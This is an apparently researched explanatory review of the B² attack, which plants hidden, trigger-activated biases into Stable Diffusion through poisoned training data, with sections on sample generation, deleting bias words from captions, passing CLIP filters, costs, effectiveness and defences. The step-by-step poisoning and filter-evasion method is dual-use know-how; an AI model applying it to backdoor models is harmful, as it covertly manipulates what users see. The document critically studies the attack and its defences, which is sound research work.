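# Composite-trigger backdoors that inject bias into text-to-image models

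## What is a bias backdoor in an image model, and what is new about this one?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 3, makes a picture from a written description called the prompt. A bias backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes such a model add a visual feature when certain words occur in the prompt. An attacker has chosen the feature, and the user has not asked for it. Suppose a user types "a president writing a letter" and gets a bald president in a red tie. The picture matches the prompt, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. But the model may have learned from doctored training data to add a bald head and a red tie when "president" and "writing" appear together.

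Ali Naseh, Jaechul Roh, Eugene Bagdasarian and Amir Houmansadr, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, built this attack and later named it B², for "Backdooring Bias". They first described it in June 2024 in *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors*. They revised the paper that October as *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, and twice more in July 2025. The final version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The June 2024 version reports over a million test images. The October introduction and the final abstract report over 200,000, though the October conclusion still gives the earlier figure. For *AutoDebias* (2025), other researchers used B² to make 17 poisoned models on which to test a debiasing tool.

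### Diffusion models, poisoning and triggers

Stable Diffusion, the model that Naseh and colleagues attacked, has three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the embedding. To save computation, the network works on a compressed form of the image, which an image decoder then turns into pixels.

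To train the denoising network, developers take a captioned picture, add a known amount of noise, and have the network predict that noise. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖², where ε is the noise, z_t the noisy picture at step t, c the embedding of the caption, and ε_θ the network's prediction. This formula does not distinguish what a caption mentions from what tends to appear with it. If every training picture of a president writing shows a bald man, the network makes smaller errors by filling in a bald head, so it learns to associate those words with baldness.

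The text encoder in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore also score how well a text and an image match, since closer embeddings mean a better match. Here, CLIP is both part of the model under attack and the tool for checking whether a caption fits its picture.

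Training a text-to-image model from scratch takes vast datasets and a great deal of computing, so many users instead download a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own pictures. An attacker can interfere at either stage. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes data poisoning as adding a relatively small set of manipulated examples to the training data, so that the model works normally in most cases but misbehaves in a chosen way in some. A backdoor is a kind of targeted poisoning in which a trigger in the input activates the chosen behaviour.

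B² uses a composite trigger, two words that must both be in the prompt. Its poisoned samples pair images that show the target bias with captions that contain both trigger words but don't mention the bias. The attacker also supplies clean samples, which contain only one of the words and don't carry the bias. The model learns from the contrast to add the bias only when both words are in the prompt.

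### The attacker's aim

Naseh and colleagues define φ(x, y) to equal 1 if the picture y faithfully shows what the text x describes. Given a prompt x, an untampered model θ returns a picture y = θ(x) with φ(x, y) = 1. When x contains both trigger words, the attacker wants a poisoned model θ* to return a picture y* = θ*(x) that satisfies both φ(x, y*) = 1 and φ(z, y*) = 1, where z describes the hidden bias and x never mentions it. In the example, x is "a president writing a letter" and z is "bald, wearing a red tie". When x contains only one of the trigger words, or neither, θ* should behave like θ.

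Both conditions can hold at once because a prompt specifies so little of a picture. An image classifier returns a single label, so a backdoor that changes the label makes the answer wrong. But a text-to-image model has to fill in details that the prompt leaves out, such as a person's age, skin colour and clothes, or the wall behind them (in one of the October 2024 experiments, the planted bias is a yellow wall). A backdoor can change these details without contradicting the prompt, so a defender who compares the picture with the prompt will find no mistake.

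Untampered models also fill these gaps unevenly. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) counted what appeared in pictures generated from gender-neutral prompts. For Stable Diffusion they found "man" 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times; for Kandinsky, another open model, the counts were 2,033 and 536. A backdoor differs from this bias because somebody chose the feature and tied it to particular words. Ordinary bias makes a backdoor somewhat harder to detect, since a user who notices a pattern may well attribute it to the training data.

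### Who could do it, and to what end

The June 2024 version describes four possible attackers. An insider at the company that trains the model may be able to add and remove training samples and run several hours of training, or may only have access to the data. A company that offers its own model to the public controls the data, the training and the finished product. Naseh and colleagues imagine such a company giving away a service as good as its rivals' to spread propaganda. They think it would risk little if users found out, which seems doubtful for any firm with a reputation to lose.

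The other two attackers work from outside. One takes an open model, fine-tunes the backdoor into it and publishes the result on a platform such as Hugging Face, where users mistake it for the original. This attacker fully controls the model until release but can't control what users do to it afterwards. The other attacker works without modifying the model directly, posting poisoned pictures and captions on the web in the hope that a developer's crawler collects them and the developer's filters let them through.

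In the October 2024 version, Naseh and colleagues reduce the four cases to one set of assumptions. The attacker can add some samples to the training or fine-tuning data and knows the target model's type, but needs no access to the training process. The attacker has to know the type because the last step of the attack is to test whether the model learned the bias. An attacker who plants pictures on the web can run that test only on a substitute model, and so has the weakest position of the four.

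The same version gives an example for each of five intended harms:

| Intended harm | Trigger words | What the model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert advertising | "boy" + "eating" | a Nike T-shirt |
| Political propaganda | "president" + "writing" | a bald head and a red tie |
| Misinformation about a culture | "Chinese" + "eating" | old age |
| Racial bias | "doctor" + "reading" | dark skin |
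| Steering of sentiment | "student" + "reading" | a sad expression |

Most of these examples are better read as demonstrations of control than as harms. Naseh and colleagues present the dark-skinned doctor as a case of reinforcing harmful stereotypes, but in their ethics statement they call the examples benign and note that the same technique could make pictures of key professions more representative. The doctor example does roughly that. The advertising case is the most convincing because someone would plausibly pay for it. The authors cite experiments with text generators as evidence that hidden bias sways people, and leave the effect of biased pictures on viewers to future work.

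### Earlier attacks and the claim to be first

Attacks on text-to-image models differ in what the attacker alters, what triggers the backdoor, and whether the picture still matches the prompt. In November 2022, Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder. They trained a copy of it to give any prompt containing the trigger the embedding of a different prompt, while leaving the embeddings of all other prompts roughly unchanged. In one variant, a single Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter, makes a prompt for boats on a lake produce a picture of the singer Rick Astley, which doesn't match the prompt. Another variant keeps the scene and adds an attribute, for instance by making the picture black and white.

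Users do not type Cyrillic letters into English prompts by accident, so an attacker who relies on them also needs a way to insert them, such as a malicious tool that suggests prompt improvements. But Struppek and colleagues also used the ordinary word "male" as a trigger, attached extra attributes to it, and remarked that the method can induce "subtle, inconspicuous biases". This was effectively already a bias backdoor, although its trigger was one everyday word and B² uses two.

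BadT2I, an attack Zhai and colleagues published in May 2023, alters the denoising network and requires control over training. It can stamp a small image into the corner of the picture, replace a dog with a cat, or impose a style such as watercolour. Unlike the cat, a watercolour dog still fits a prompt for a dog. The usual trigger is an invisible character, the zero-width space.

Nightshade, by Shawn Shan and colleagues (2023), is closer to B² in method because it works through training data alone. Its poisoned images look normal, and an attacker needs only a few because any single concept, such as "dog", is rare in a large training set. Naseh and colleagues illustrate the difference in outcome with a request for a fluffy dog. A model under the Nightshade attack may draw a cat, so the user sees at once that something is wrong, while a model with a bias backdoor still draws a dog, but usually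 a goldendoodle.

The attack closest in purpose to this one is *BAGM*, which Vice, Akhtar and colleagues published in July 2023. They imagined a fast-food chain that pays a technology firm to make the chain's branding appear whenever a prompt contains the word "burger", blended into the scene so that users do not object. They built such backdoors at three points in the system: the tokenizer (which cuts the prompt into pieces), the text encoder and the image-generating network. For training, they collected about 1,400 branded pictures of McDonald's burgers, Coca-Cola drinks and Starbucks coffee. In *Quantifying Bias*, published in December 2023, Vice and colleagues used backdoors of this kind to make models with a known bias so that they could check their bias measures.

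Backdoors that plant a bias while still fitting the prompt had existed for about a year when B² appeared. Neither 2024 version of the B² paper cites *BAGM* or *Quantifying Bias*. Their description of earlier attacks as producing irrelevant images from mismatched captions is too broad, because it doesn't fit *BAGM* or the attribute and style attacks of Struppek and Zhai.

Naseh and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that to their knowledge they are the first to use composite triggers in generative models. They credit Fanchao Qi and colleagues (2021) with using multiple triggers in language models. BadT2I complicates this claim too. In a side experiment, Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger and at first found that parts of it were enough to produce the planted image. They then changed the part of the training that preserves normal behaviour. Half of the time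 they put fragments of the phrase in front of the caption, and the other half they inserted the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. After that, the planted image appeared only when the complete phrase opened the prompt. The clean samples in B² serve much the same purpose as those fragments.

The trigger is still new in that its two words can stand apart in an ordinary sentence. Someone might well ask for a doctor reading a chart, but nobody opens a prompt with "I love diffusion" by chance. The final abstract also emphasizes common words that benign users may type inadvertently, and it no longer contains the word "composite". B² is also new in its combination of properties. It needs only training data, its captions accurately describe their pictures, and a largely automatic process can produce samples for almost any pair of words and any visible feature for less than $20.

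(A similar name invites confusion. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) is about two tampered components, a text encoder and a diffusion model, that work in sequence. Its trigger can be a single word or even a single character.)

### Later attacks

Later work has moved away from fixed trigger words. Huang (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attaches a module to a finished model instead of altering the training data. The module shifts each prompt's embedding in a precomputed direction and adapts the shift to the prompt. The resulting bias takes different forms in different scenes rather than showing up as a single visible mark such as skin colour, and the picture keeps the meaning of the prompt. Silent Branding, also presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, uses no trigger. After training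 on pictures that contain a brand's logo, the model adds the logo to its output for ordinary prompts. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps a trigger but defines it by meaning. The attacker trains the model on many paraphrases with the same subject, action, object and scene, so the exact wording matters less.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) introduced an attack that adds nearly invisible noise to the training pictures and uses a composite trigger of synonyms and rearranged sentences. Its abstract calls this the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image diffusion models, meaning that the poisoned pictures match their captions. But B² already met that definition, because Naseh and colleagues had discarded every picture that CLIP scored as a poor match for its text, and a caption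 such as "president writing a speech" is true of a bald president in a red tie. The 2026 attack does give a human reviewer much less to notice, since its noise is barely visible, whereas someone who looked through a few hundred B² samples would see one bald president after another.

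## How is the bias planted, and what does it cost?

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Naseh and colleagues divide the attack into four stages. The attacker chooses two trigger words and a bias, makes training samples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then checks whether the model has picked up the bias. In the July 2025 version, they count three stages and treat the check separately. For example, an attacker might choose "doctor" and "reading" as the trigger words and a dark-skinned doctor as the target.

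### Choosing the words and the bias

Each trigger pair joins a noun to a verb or an adjective. Naseh and colleagues chose such pairs because people readily combine the two words in ordinary sentences.

A two-word trigger is harder to plant than a single-word one, because the model has to react to the pair but not to either word alone. But a defender then has far more combinations to search.

The choice also depends on what the target model draws well. Stable Diffusion draws some subjects poorly, so Naseh and colleagues kept mainly to popular occupations such as doctor. Their results therefore come from words that suit the attack and may not carry over to subjects the model draws badly.

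### Why the attacker generates the pictures

An attacker could try to collect suitable pictures from the web. To see how many exist, Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an open collection of some 400 million web pictures with captions. They counted the captions that contain both trigger words, and then the pictures among these that also show the bias:

| Trigger words | Bias | Captions with both words | Pictures that also show the bias |
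| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "doctor" + "reading" | dark-skinned doctor | 791 | 20 |
| "Einstein" + "writing" | top hat | 88 | 0 |
| "president" + "writing" | bald head and red tie | 1,005 | 1 |
| "Chinese" + "eating" | old age | 1,873 | 58 |
| "professor" + "cinematic" | female professor | 7 | 0 |

The attack uses 400 poisoned samples. LAION-400M would supply only 20 of them for the doctor example and none for the Einstein example. Web pictures also vary in quality, and some links stop working when a domain name expires. With an image generator, the attacker can generate as many pictures as the attack needs.

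The low counts may also explain why a few hundred samples can be enough. If a developer trained a model on LAION-400M with 400 poisoned samples mixed in, those samples would make up about a third of the captions with "doctor" and "reading", or more than four fifths of those with "Einstein" and "writing". Nightshade exploits the same scarcity for single concepts, and a pair of words is rarer than either word alone. These shares are calculations, not experimental results. Naseh and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model from scratch, so they tested the web-crawling scenario by fine-tuning an existing model on data that included poisoned samples.

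### Naming the bias and then deleting it

To make the poisoned samples, the attacker has GPT-4 write short scene descriptions that contain both trigger words and the bias, with varied places and actions. GPT-4 then rewrites each description in a style that suits Midjourney, which generates the image. One published example describes a black doctor reading ancient medical texts in a dim library.

The attacker then keeps the picture but deletes the words for the bias from its caption, and the whole attack depends on this deletion. The caption still mentions a doctor reading ancient medical texts, but no longer mentions skin colour. Midjourney makes the picture y from the full prompt x, while the model under attack trains on the pair (x − B, y), where B is the deleted words.

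This works because the squared error in the training formula given earlier is smallest when the network predicts the average of all the noise consistent with the noisy picture and the shortened caption, and every such picture in the poisoned samples shows dark skin. The caption matters most when the picture is nearly all noise, because the network then has little other information to use.

The network already links the word "black" with dark skin, so it would have had little to learn if the word had stayed in the caption. Without the word, the network has to link the skin colour to something else in the caption. The places and actions change from sample to sample, so "doctor" and "reading" predict dark skin more reliably than any other words.

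Naseh and colleagues warn that training on these pictures could have the unintended effect of shifting the model's output towards Midjourney's general look. They leave measuring the size of this effect to future work.

### Why the attack also needs clean samples

Naseh and colleagues note that fine-tuning on poisoned samples alone can slightly bias the output even when a prompt contains only one of the trigger words. If every training picture with "doctor" in its caption shows dark skin, the model can reduce its errors by giving dark skin to all doctors, or to everyone who reads. The attacker doesn't want this, because a bias that appears for every doctor is easier to notice.

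The attacker therefore adds 400 clean samples whose captions contain "doctor" but not "reading", and 400 with "reading" but not "doctor". Two thirds of the 1,200 samples are now clean. A model that gives dark skin to every doctor, or to every reader, makes errors on these clean samples. To fit the whole set, it must apply the bias only when both words appear. In practice the models learn this rule imperfectly, and some bias still appears in images generated from prompts with one trigger word.

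Naseh and colleagues give two accounts of where the clean samples came from. They write in their list of datasets that the clean samples came from a collection of prompts and pictures that users had made on Midjourney's Discord server, but they write in their explanation of sample generation that they made the clean samples with GPT-4 and Midjourney, just like the poisoned ones. Both accounts appear in the June 2024 and July 2025 versions.

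The source of the clean pictures affects the cost and could also affect what the model learns. Pictures from real users would include some dark-skinned doctors unless somebody removed them. Naseh and colleagues' written description requires clean pictures to be free of the bias, but their pseudocode doesn't check for this. If an attacker removed every dark-skinned doctor from the clean samples, the model might learn to draw fewer of them whenever the doctor is not reading. The tests on this pair showed no such effect, and dark skin instead became more common even when the prompt contained only one of the two words.

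### Passing the CLIP filter

Developers who collect training data from the web often use CLIP to remove pictures that don't match their captions. The score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the text, t, and that of the picture, v:

(t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

LAION-400M excludes image-caption pairs that scored below 0.3. This kind of filter works well against attacks that pair a caption about a dog with a picture of a cat.

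Naseh and colleagues apply the same threshold to their own samples. Before filtering, thousands of pairs from their pipeline had an average score of 0.33 ± 0.03, and about 78% scored above 0.3. The attacker discards the rest before release, so a developer who applies the same version of CLIP with the same threshold will remove none of the remaining samples. A stricter threshold would remove some of them, but also unpoisoned pairs that score just above 0.3.

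The shortened captions accurately describe their images, so the filter finds no mismatch. It scores one image-caption pair at a time, so it cannot detect the poisoning, which shows only as a pattern across hundreds of samples.

It is unclear whether the 78% pass rate was measured on full or shortened captions. In the main text, Naseh and colleagues delete the bias from the caption before scoring the image-caption pair, but in the July 2025 pseudocode they score the pair first and delete the bias afterwards. A developer's filter receives only the shortened caption, which may score lower because it has lost an accurate detail. If the 78% came from full captions, the pass rate for shortened ones could be lower.

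### Fine-tuning and the automatic check

The fine-tuning is ordinary. The training data does all the work, so the person who runs the training need not know about the attack.

To check the result, the attacker generates pictures from test prompts and passes them to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. For the doctor pair, the attacker asks whether each picture contains a dark-skinned person, and the share of "yes" answers is the bias rate. For the bald president in a red tie, the attacker asks two questions, one about the hair and one about the tie. The attempt counts as a failure if the bias rate stays below the attacker's threshold.

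The question about the doctor is broader than the target because it doesn't specify who in the picture must have dark skin. An image of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned patient also counts, and an untampered model can generate such images too. The increase in the bias rate over the untampered model's rate is therefore a better measure of the attack than the rate itself.

### What the attack costs

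The attacker spends most of the money on generating images. Naseh and colleagues paid Midjourney 2 to 3 cents per generation. They assume that about 80% of the images pass the CLIP filter, so 500 generations give 400 usable images for $10 to $15. The measured pass rate was 78%, at which the attacker would need 13 more generations, for less than 40 cents extra.

GPT-4 charges by the token, a word or part of a word. Each sample takes about 500 tokens of input and at most 20 of output, or 250,000 and 10,000 for the full 500. Naseh and colleagues use the same token counts in July 2025 as in June 2024, but a lower price:

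| Item | June 2024 version | July 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures | $10 to $15 | $10 to $15 |
| GPT-4 prompts | $2.80 | $0.725 |
| Total | $12.80 to $17.80 | $10.725 to $15.725 |
| Total with repeated prompts | $5.30 to $6.30 | $3.225 to $4.225 |

Repeating prompts saves money because Midjourney returns a grid of pictures for each generation. The attacker can presumably use several pictures from one grid with the same caption, which cuts the cost of the pictures to between $2.50 and $3.50. Both totals for repeated prompts are slightly too high because they include the full price of GPT-4, even though the attacker would need fewer prompts. In the abstract published by USENIX, Naseh and colleagues give the cost as $10 to $15, which matches the price of the pictures alone when prompts aren't repeated.

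These sums cover only the poisoned samples. If the attacker also generates the 800 clean samples, that would take about 1,000 more generations at the same pass rate and add $20 to $30 at the same prices. The images for the whole set would then cost $30 to $45, which is three times the published figure but still very little. The attacker could instead take the clean samples for free from the existing Midjourney collection, which has plenty. Naseh and colleagues found 12,482 prompts with "doctor" and 18,614 with "reading" among roughly 7 million samples from it.

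The sums also leave out the computing time for fine-tuning and for the automatic check. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model has to pay for both. An attacker who plants samples on the web leaves the training to the developer, but has to host the pictures and get a crawler to collect them. Naseh and colleagues don't estimate what that would cost, and it may well be harder for an outsider than making the samples.

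## How often does the bias appear, and would anyone notice?

Naseh and colleagues evaluate the attack by measuring bias rate and utility for both the backdoored model and the original. Utility is how well the pictures fit their prompts. They measure it with CLIPScore, the average CLIP similarity between prompt and picture.

### Checking the automatic judge

The tests produced far too many pictures for people to inspect, so the bias rates are based on labels from LLaVA 1.5. To check those labels, Naseh and colleagues had people judge 500 pictures for dark skin and 500 for a top hat. People labeled 89.0% of the first set as showing dark skin and LLaVA labeled 87.4%, with matching labels on 97.6% of the pictures. For the top hat, both rates were 73.4%, but the labels matched on only 90.4% of the pictures. The rates were equal because the 48 disagreements were evenly split, 24 in each direction.

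That is good enough for a bias rate, which is an average. But the check covers only two of the features. Old age is the most doubtful of the others, because even people disagree about who looks old.

### One prompt, then three hundred

The October 2024 version describes two tests. In the easier one, the team gave each backdoored model one fixed prompt and generated 1,000 pictures from different starting noise. The bias appeared in 74.3% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the case, and in about 94% on average.

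The harder test, which is closer to real use, has 300 prompts for each case: 100 of up to 12 tokens, 100 of 15 to 25, and 100 of more than 30. The team generated 20 pictures from each prompt, so every rate below is based on 6,000 pictures. "Clean" means the original model, given prompts that contain both trigger words.

| Trigger words | Planted bias | Model | Backdoored | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
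| "doctor" + "reading" | dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 80.8% | 18.2% |
| "president" + "writing" | bald head and red tie | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 12.0% |
| "professor" + "cinematic" | female professor | Stable Diffusion XL | 68.5% | 8.6% |
| "Chinese" + "eating" | old age | Stable Diffusion XL | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| "Einstein" + "writing" | top hat | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 47.4% | 6.9% |
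| "president" + "writing" | yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 50.2% | 13.5% |

The backdoored models average about 63% here, compared with 94% with a fixed prompt. The many other details in a long prompt probably reduce the two trigger words' influence on the picture.

A backdoored rate can be high partly because the clean rate was already high. With the triggers "Chinese" and "eating", the backdoored model draws an old person 68.8% of the time, the second-highest rate in the table, but the original model already does so 43.9% of the time. The attack therefore adds only 25 percentage points, the smallest rise of the six, while the doctor backdoor adds 63.

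The test prompts may explain some of that high clean rate. When the team asked GPT-4 for long prompts about Chinese people eating, they gave it examples that included an elder eating mooncakes, a young woman eating dumplings and a teenager eating baozi. If GPT-4 followed these examples, some test prompts specified an age. Any model that follows its prompt, backdoored or not, will draw the elder as old, and a backdoor can't make the teenager old without contradicting the prompt.

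Naseh and colleagues could not collect enough real prompts containing both trigger words, so they used GPT-4 to write all of them. They also used it to write the captions for the poisoned samples. The test prompts are therefore probably more similar to the training captions than real users' prompts would be, which would make the attack look more effective than it is in practice.

None of the rates comes with a margin of error. Pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 6,000 pictures from 300 prompts carry less information than 6,000 independent ones. But even if all 20 pictures from each prompt agreed, the standard error of a rate would be at most √(0.25/300), or 2.9 percentage points, and every rise in the table is many times larger.

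The original model is an imperfect baseline, because comparing against it doesn't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of Midjourney's general look. A copy fine-tuned on unbiased Midjourney pictures would have been better. Midjourney's look can hardly explain the top hats, but it could account for part of the smaller changes.

Another team has since repeated the attack. *AutoDebias* reports a success rate of about 90% before any defence, for 17 backdoors with the same mix of 400 poisoned and 800 clean samples. The example prompts in its supplement are about as short as "A doctor reading a book", so the 90% is more comparable to the result of the fixed-prompt test than to the result for the 300 varied prompts. Some of the 17 pairs would also score high without an attack, because an untampered model presumably draws most working nurses as women and many magicians in top hats. Still,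 the replication makes it unlikely that the original results depended on a few lucky choices of words.

Both 2024 versions of the paper test only Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL 1.0, released in 2022 and 2023. *AutoDebias* used FLUX, a newer image generator, to make its poisoned pictures, but its example outputs come from Stable Diffusion 2. How well the attack works on newer models is therefore unclear.

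### One trigger word is often enough

In June 2024, Naseh and colleagues wrote that when only part of the trigger is present, the model produces "outputs indistinguishable from those generated under normal conditions". Their own measurements contradict this. The October version gives the rates for prompts that contain just one of the two words, first for the clean model and then for the backdoored one:

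| Planted bias | First word alone | Second word alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female professor | "professor": 14.7% → 59.7% | "cinematic": 15.8% → 37.9% |
| Dark skin | "doctor": 16.6% → 33.9% | "reading": 9.8% → 31.1% |
| Old age | "Chinese": 32.1% → 42.6% | "eating": 23.1% → 29.8% |
| Bald head and red tie | "president": 8.5% → 18.6% | "writing": 0.3% → 1.0% |
| Top hat | "Einstein": 7.8% → 13.4% | "writing": 5.4% → 6.4% |
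| Yellow wall | "president": 19.4% → 20.4% | "writing": 20.4% → 22.9% |

"Professor" alone raises the share of women by 45 points, three quarters of the rise that both words produce, so this is in effect a one-word backdoor that "cinematic" strengthens somewhat. Single words have less effect in the doctor case, but either one still at least doubles the rate. "President" alone raises the rate of bald heads by 10 points but barely affects the rate of yellow walls, where the changes are small enough to be noise.

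Naseh and colleagues list the professor case as a limitation but say it is not critical in most instances. They don't know why some words leak more than others. There are two possible explanations, though neither has evidence behind it yet. The clean samples may have balanced the poisoned ones better for some words than for others. If the 400 clean samples with "professor" included many women, they would have done little to teach the model that a professor is usually male unless the picture is cinematic. The yellow wall might also leak less because walls have no close connection with being a president, whereas the model has to give every professor it draws a sex.

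When the prompt contains neither trigger word, the backdoored models behave almost normally. The planted feature appears at most 1.9 percentage points more often than in the original model's images. This fits the more careful wording of the final abstract, where Naseh and colleagues claim only that the model's utility remains intact when the triggers are absent.

Counting one feature can miss other changes. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* criticises standard tests for mainly measuring whether the trigger works and the pictures look good. It finds that attacks on the text encoder also distort how the model interprets prompts without a trigger. B² works through training data, so this finding may not apply to it. If B² did cause similar distortion, the 2024 tests would detect it only where it made the pictures fit their prompts worse or happened to add the planted feature. The tests also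 leave out related words such as "physician" or "nurse", to which the association might spread.

### How many samples the attack needs

The attacker can adjust how often the bias leaks into prompts with only one trigger word. With the number of poisoned samples fixed, Naseh and colleagues found that adding clean samples made this leakage much rarer. They then fixed the number of clean samples and tried 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 poisoned ones. More poisoned samples raised the bias rate for prompts with both words and, more slowly, for prompts with one. An attacker who wants a stronger effect therefore has to accept more leakage or add more clean samples.

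These experiments apply to an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning set. An outsider who plants pictures on the web cannot control what else is in the set, so Naseh and colleagues also mixed the poisoned samples into larger sets of 10,000 to 200,000 samples. Each set contained the usual 400 poisoned samples and 400 clean ones for each trigger word. In the largest set, poisoned samples made up 0.2% of the data, and the bias rate was still well above the original model's.

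The large sets dilute the poison less than their size suggests. They came from the collection of Midjourney prompts and pictures, in which "doctor" and "reading" occur together about once in 2.5 million samples, so a random draw of 200,000 would most likely contain no such pair. The extra samples therefore gave the model almost no clean examples of doctors reading to counteract the poison. In LAION-400M, the poisoned samples would have to compete with hundreds of captions that contain both words.

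The test also started from a model that was already trained. Training from scratch on 400 million pictures would dilute 400 poisoned samples 2,000 times more than the largest test did, and the model would keep learning from other data long after seeing the poisoned samples. The result supports only the weaker claim that a model could acquire the backdoor when a developer updates it on newly collected data.

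### The argument for stealth

Naseh and colleagues give two reasons why users would not notice the bias. One is that the pictures still fit their prompts. When both trigger words are present, the backdoored model's average CLIPScore is at most 0.13 lower than the original's, and typical scores are around 20. For the doctor example, the score falls from 20.155 to 20.143. They argue that users care mainly about this fit and tend to overlook the rest of the picture.

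The scores show that the attack leaves the model useful. (In the June table, the original Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL both score exactly 22.125 on prompts without triggers, which looks like a copied figure.) But the scores are poor evidence about what people notice, because the attack adds a feature that the prompt neither asks for nor rules out. Many people would wonder why Einstein is wearing a top hat, but the score barely changes because an image with the hat fits "Einstein writing postcards" about as well as one without it.

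Their other reason is that the bias rate stays below 100%. If every picture showed the bias, users would be more likely to see the pattern, so the attacker should aim for an effect that is noticeable but not too strong. This is reasonable advice for an attacker, but it is too forgiving as a way to judge results, because a high rate counts as success and a low one as stealth. Naseh and colleagues don't say at what rate users would become suspicious, and they used 400 poisoned samples in all the main tests rather than aiming for a particular rate.

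If a service returns four pictures for each prompt and the pictures vary independently, then at a bias rate of 80.8%, all four would show a dark-skinned person roughly 43% of the time. With the original model, this would happen about once in 900 prompts. The top hat's rate is 47.4%, so all four pictures would include one about 5% of the time.

Whether users would find this strange depends on what they expected. A user who gets four dark-skinned doctors may think nothing of it, or may assume that the company wanted more diverse pictures. Four pictures of an old person eating noodles would surprise almost nobody. Two pictures of Einstein in a top hat would seem odder, even though the bias rate is lower. So the least noticeable biases tend to be those the original model already produces fairly often, and in those cases the attack can add less.

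Only a study with people can show whether users notice the bias, and neither 2024 version includes one. People did check LLaVA's answers, but they knew which feature to look for. Work on related attacks does include human evaluation. Huang showed participants a normal picture and a biased one side by side, in random order. Participants were asked first which one looked anomalous and then which one looked biased, so that the second question could not reveal what to look for in the first. They could also answer "Not Sure". *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) also uses human evaluation, along with automatic logo detection, to support its claim that the planted logos are hard to notice.

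Such a study of B² would cost little to run. Participants would need to see many pictures generated from the same trigger pair, because they couldn't detect the bias from a single picture of a bald president.

Some evidence suggests that users pay attention to details they never asked for. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) used data from 133 crowdworkers and interviews with 14 people to study how people of different gender identities and nationalities experience harmful portrayals in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The model was not backdoored, and people who take part in a study on this subject are likely to look more closely than usual. But the study casts doubt on the assumption that users care about little beyond whether a picture matches the prompt, at least when it shows people like themselves.

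### How many users would set it off?

Naseh and colleagues warn that ordinary users may trigger the backdoor by accident, but their count from June 2024 suggests that this would happen very rarely with the word pairs they tested. Among some 7 million Midjourney prompts, they found "doctor" with "reading" 3 times, "Chinese" with "eating" 8 times, "writing" with "Einstein" twice, and "writing" with "president" twice. "Professor" and "cinematic" never occurred together.

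These counts may be too low. "Cinematic" appears in about 14% of all the prompts. If it were equally common in the 2,399 prompts with "professor", around 335 of them would contain it, so the reported count of zero is hard to believe. By the same reasoning, "doctor" and "reading" should appear together by chance in about 31 prompts. Naseh and colleagues don't describe how they counted. But even 31 prompts in 7 million is only about one in 240,000.

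In the June version, Naseh and colleagues suggest measuring how undetectable the attack is by the chance that users type both trigger words. Users are unlikely to type a rare pair by accident, but the backdoor then influences almost nobody, which defeats the purpose of propaganda or advertising.

Leakage, which the clean samples are meant to prevent, might then affect users more than the backdoor does. If the Midjourney users had generated one picture per prompt with the backdoored doctor model, the 3 prompts with both words would have produced about 2 additional pictures with a dark-skinned person at the measured rates. The roughly 31,000 prompts with only one of the words would have produced about 6,100. The second figure is probably too high, since many real prompts with "reading" don't involve a person, but it is still far larger than the first.

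An attacker could choose more popular words. Midjourney prompts also lean towards art and fantasy, and people who need pictures for a clinic's website would ask for doctors reading more often. But a pair that many people type is likely to be common in captions too. If the attacker plants samples on the web, the 400 poisoned samples would then be mixed with more clean ones, and the attacker would probably need more than 400.

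## Can the backdoor be found and removed?

Defending against B² can mean finding unknown trigger words, checking a suspected pair, or removing a known bias. Finding unknown trigger words is the hardest, and most defences with published results on B² don't address it, since they start from prompts that already contain both words.

### Searching for unknown trigger words

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Naseh and colleagues argue that a defender can't search every combination of trigger words. They count 1,000,000 two-word combinations from a vocabulary of 1,000, but that total counts "doctor, reading" and "reading, doctor" separately and includes each word paired with itself. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 distinct pairs of different words. They also argue that testing each combination would require many pictures from varied prompts, while image services charge for pictures and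 limit requests.

The figures Naseh and colleagues give for the attack allow a rough estimate of what the search would cost, though they don't make one themselves. At 2 to 3 cents for a grid of four pictures, 20 pictures of each pair would cost 10 to 15 cents, and the whole search about $50,000 to $75,000. Few users could afford that, but a company that sells access to an image model could. It would have no request limit on its own model and would pay only for computing. It would also need software to check ten million pictures for a feature that nobody has described.

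The cost of testing rises steeply with vocabulary size and trigger length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 50 million pairs, which would cost $5 million to $7.5 million to test at the same rate. Testing three-word triggers from the original 1,000 words would cost $17 million to $25 million. But a defender can skip many pairs. The published triggers all join a noun to a verb or an adjective, so with 500 nouns and 500 verbs and adjectives, only 250,000 pairs need testing. A company could also start with the pairs its users type, since a backdoor on any other pair wouldn't affect them.

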